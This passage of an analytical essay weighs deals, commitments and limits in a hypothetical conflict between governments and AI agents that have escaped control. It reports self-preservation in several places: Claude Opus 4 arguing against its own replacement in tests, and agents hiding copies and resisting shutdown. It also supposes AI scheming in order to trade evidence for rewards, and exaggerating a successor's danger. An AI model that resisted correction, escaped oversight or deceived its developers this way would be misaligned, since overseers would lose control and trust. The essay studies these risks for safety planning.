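Some things an AI can offer in a deal are easy to check. *A taxonomy of barriers* treats immediate evidence of misalignment as the most promising thing to trade for, and recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete soon. But people may not know until much later whether an AI has kept a promise not to attempt a takeover.

In the imagined conflict, security flaws might be the easiest thing to trade. Revealing a hidden flaw is a poor way for the agents to prove their strength, because the government would repair it, but in a trade the government would give something in return for the chance to make that repair. Each side could verify such an exchange within days, and a series of them would reduce the damage the agents could do.

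A promise to have no other copies is much harder to check. The agents could show the government ten sites and hide an eleventh. Redwood Research proposes holding back most of the payment, which gives the AI a stake in a future that people control. That should help if the AI cares about the distant future and expects people to remain in control, but an AI that expected a successor to win would value the payment much less.

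A deal with one copy of an AI model also has to bind the other copies. Redwood Research suggests informing them by training the model on documents about the agreement. Agents outside the developer's control would have to tell one another about it, and the government would need to know whether they had.

### A promise that already exists

Developers have begun to make limited, unilateral promises. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but does not promise to act on them. One reason for these commitments is safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, preferred to do so ethically, and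 misbehaved when it had no other option.

When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it did more than it had promised. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying subscribers and gave it a newsletter after the model asked in an interview for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models, and it acknowledges that a model's answers in such interviews may depend on how much the model trusts the company.

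Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights comes close to the "delete nothing" limit suggested earlier. Because the promise has no conditions, Anthropic cannot threaten deletion in a negotiation without breaking its word. The promise reduces what a model loses by giving in, which may make resistance less attractive. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on digital minds, considers the promise a good precedent but doubts its direct value. A model may gain little from storage if nobody runs it again. The promise would also fail if the company collapsed or if a government ordered it to destroy the weights.

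### Promises that are hard to break

Other proposals try to make breaking a promise disadvantageous or impossible. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AI systems, Alice and Bob, dividing a resource. Before they bargain, each can commit to a program that determines its demands and what it will do if they fail to agree. The program can respond to the other side's program. For example, Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program will eventually give in. Otherwise, she might accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

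Humans and AI systems could in principle write a limit such as "I will confine myself to money and computing if your program does the same." If each side could read the other's program, neither would have to estimate whether the other was likely to hold back.

The danger arises before bargaining, when each side has a reason to commit to a favourable demand. If Alice commits to demanding 50 percent of a resource and Bob commits to demanding 70, their demands total 120 percent, and each turns to a fallback, which may be conflict. DiGiovanni notes that an agent may even stop receiving information about the other's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing first.

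His model covers two AI systems that can make fully credible commitments and have no private information. He expects real systems to fall short of this, but doubts that the difference will change which remedies are most promising. It might change them in a conflict with humans, because a government has no source code for the other side to inspect. A government could automate retaliation to make its threat more believable, but the software would also retaliate for accidents. An AI agent that published its code might reveal how to find or disable it.

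DiGiovanni's list of possible commitments includes the surrogate goal, an extra concern that a system adopts so that others threaten that concern instead of something that matters more. For example, developers might train the agents to care as much about a worthless digital token as about their own operation. A government could then threaten the token, which would give the AI side something to lose, and nobody would suffer if the government carried out the threat. But the agents would need to have the goal before the conflict and keep it when they could change themselves.

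Patell and Guest discuss commitments between states, and some of their ideas also apply to AI agents. A government can commit itself by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country benefited, and voters would probably be no stricter about a promise to AI agents. They also describe foreclosure guarantees, which make a feared action difficult or impossible. The government could give copies of the agents' weights to institutions in several countries, so that no single country could delete them all. But it would then be unable to ensure that the agents never ran again, and it may want to keep that ability.

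### Would limits make conflict more likely?

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what later writers called the stability-instability paradox. If two nuclear powers are confident that neither will start an all-out war, each may feel safer starting a small one. Many analysts see the 1999 Kargil conflict as an example. Pakistani troops seized positions on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, and India drove them back without sending its ground troops across the line.

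Suppose the agents would gain 10 from a conflict that stayed limited and lose 100 from a total one. If they thought there was a 20 percent chance of escalation, the expected value of starting a conflict would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and they would not start one. If agreed limits cut the chance to 5 percent, the expected value would be 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and they would start one, so the limits would have created a 5 percent risk of total war where there had been none.

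If conflicts would happen anyway, the same limits reduce the risk of total war in each from 20 to 5 percent. Total war then becomes more likely overall only if the limits make conflicts more than four times as frequent. Defenders of limits can argue that some conflict is likely whatever anyone plans, because the agents want to keep running and the government wants to stop them.

The paradox applies more to some proposals than to others. Price lists and borders make fighting safer, so they may encourage it. Deals, trade and stored weights work mainly by making peace or surrender more attractive. A government worried about the paradox could adopt the second group first and leave some uncertainty about how it would respond to an attack.

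A limited conflict may not lead back to negotiations either. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges considers the suggestion that AI systems could fight a limited war and then resume bargaining, but replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might make that impossible.

### Paying for threats

A government that rewards agents for holding back may encourage others to make threats. Transformer gives the example of an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which could encourage a model to scheme and save the evidence. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggests that an early system could also exaggerate the danger from its successor to get a better deal.

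Paying for evidence that people can check immediately would make exaggeration harder, and a fixed payment for a full confession would remove the reward for accumulating more offences. The sanctuary would also give agents that would have stayed a reason to leave if escape earns an allowance and good behaviour earns nothing. Governments and developers would need to offer the best terms to systems that come forward before escaping, worse terms to those that surrender afterwards, and the worst terms to those that attack.

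Even then, any reward for restraint gives the agents some benefit from being dangerous. Patell and Guest answer a similar objection to reassuring a rival state by arguing that the United States would do so for its own sake, because a preventive war would do it great harm even if it would probably win. The same reasoning supports a settlement with AI agents only while fighting them would be worse than the settlement and its effect on later systems.

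### Would the effort be better spent elsewhere?

Territory and money can increase the agents' power, and human leverage may decline as AI systems become less dependent on people, so it is risky to rely on a settlement for long. Critics can reasonably argue that successful alignment would remove most of the need for limits, and that companies could avoid the problem by not building systems that might fight people. Preparing for a contained conflict might also make it easier for a company to justify releasing a dangerous system.

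Defenders reply that work on limits and work on alignment can proceed together. Redwood Research wants early systems to help with alignment research and to expose flaws that later systems could exploit. Goldstein's approach is meant to work whatever goals AI systems have, so it would matter most if alignment failed. Neither point rebuts the case against building such systems, but companies are building more capable ones, and a promise to stop would also be hard to verify.

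Torges adds that developers may find it easier to agree now than their successors would, because they do not yet know which arrangement would favour them. He also cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western students offered 42 to 48 percent on average, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Systems trained separately might likewise learn different ideas of a fair offer, and fight over an offer that one of them considered generous. Developers could test their systems against each other and against people before release, when they could still retrain them if a negotiation failed.
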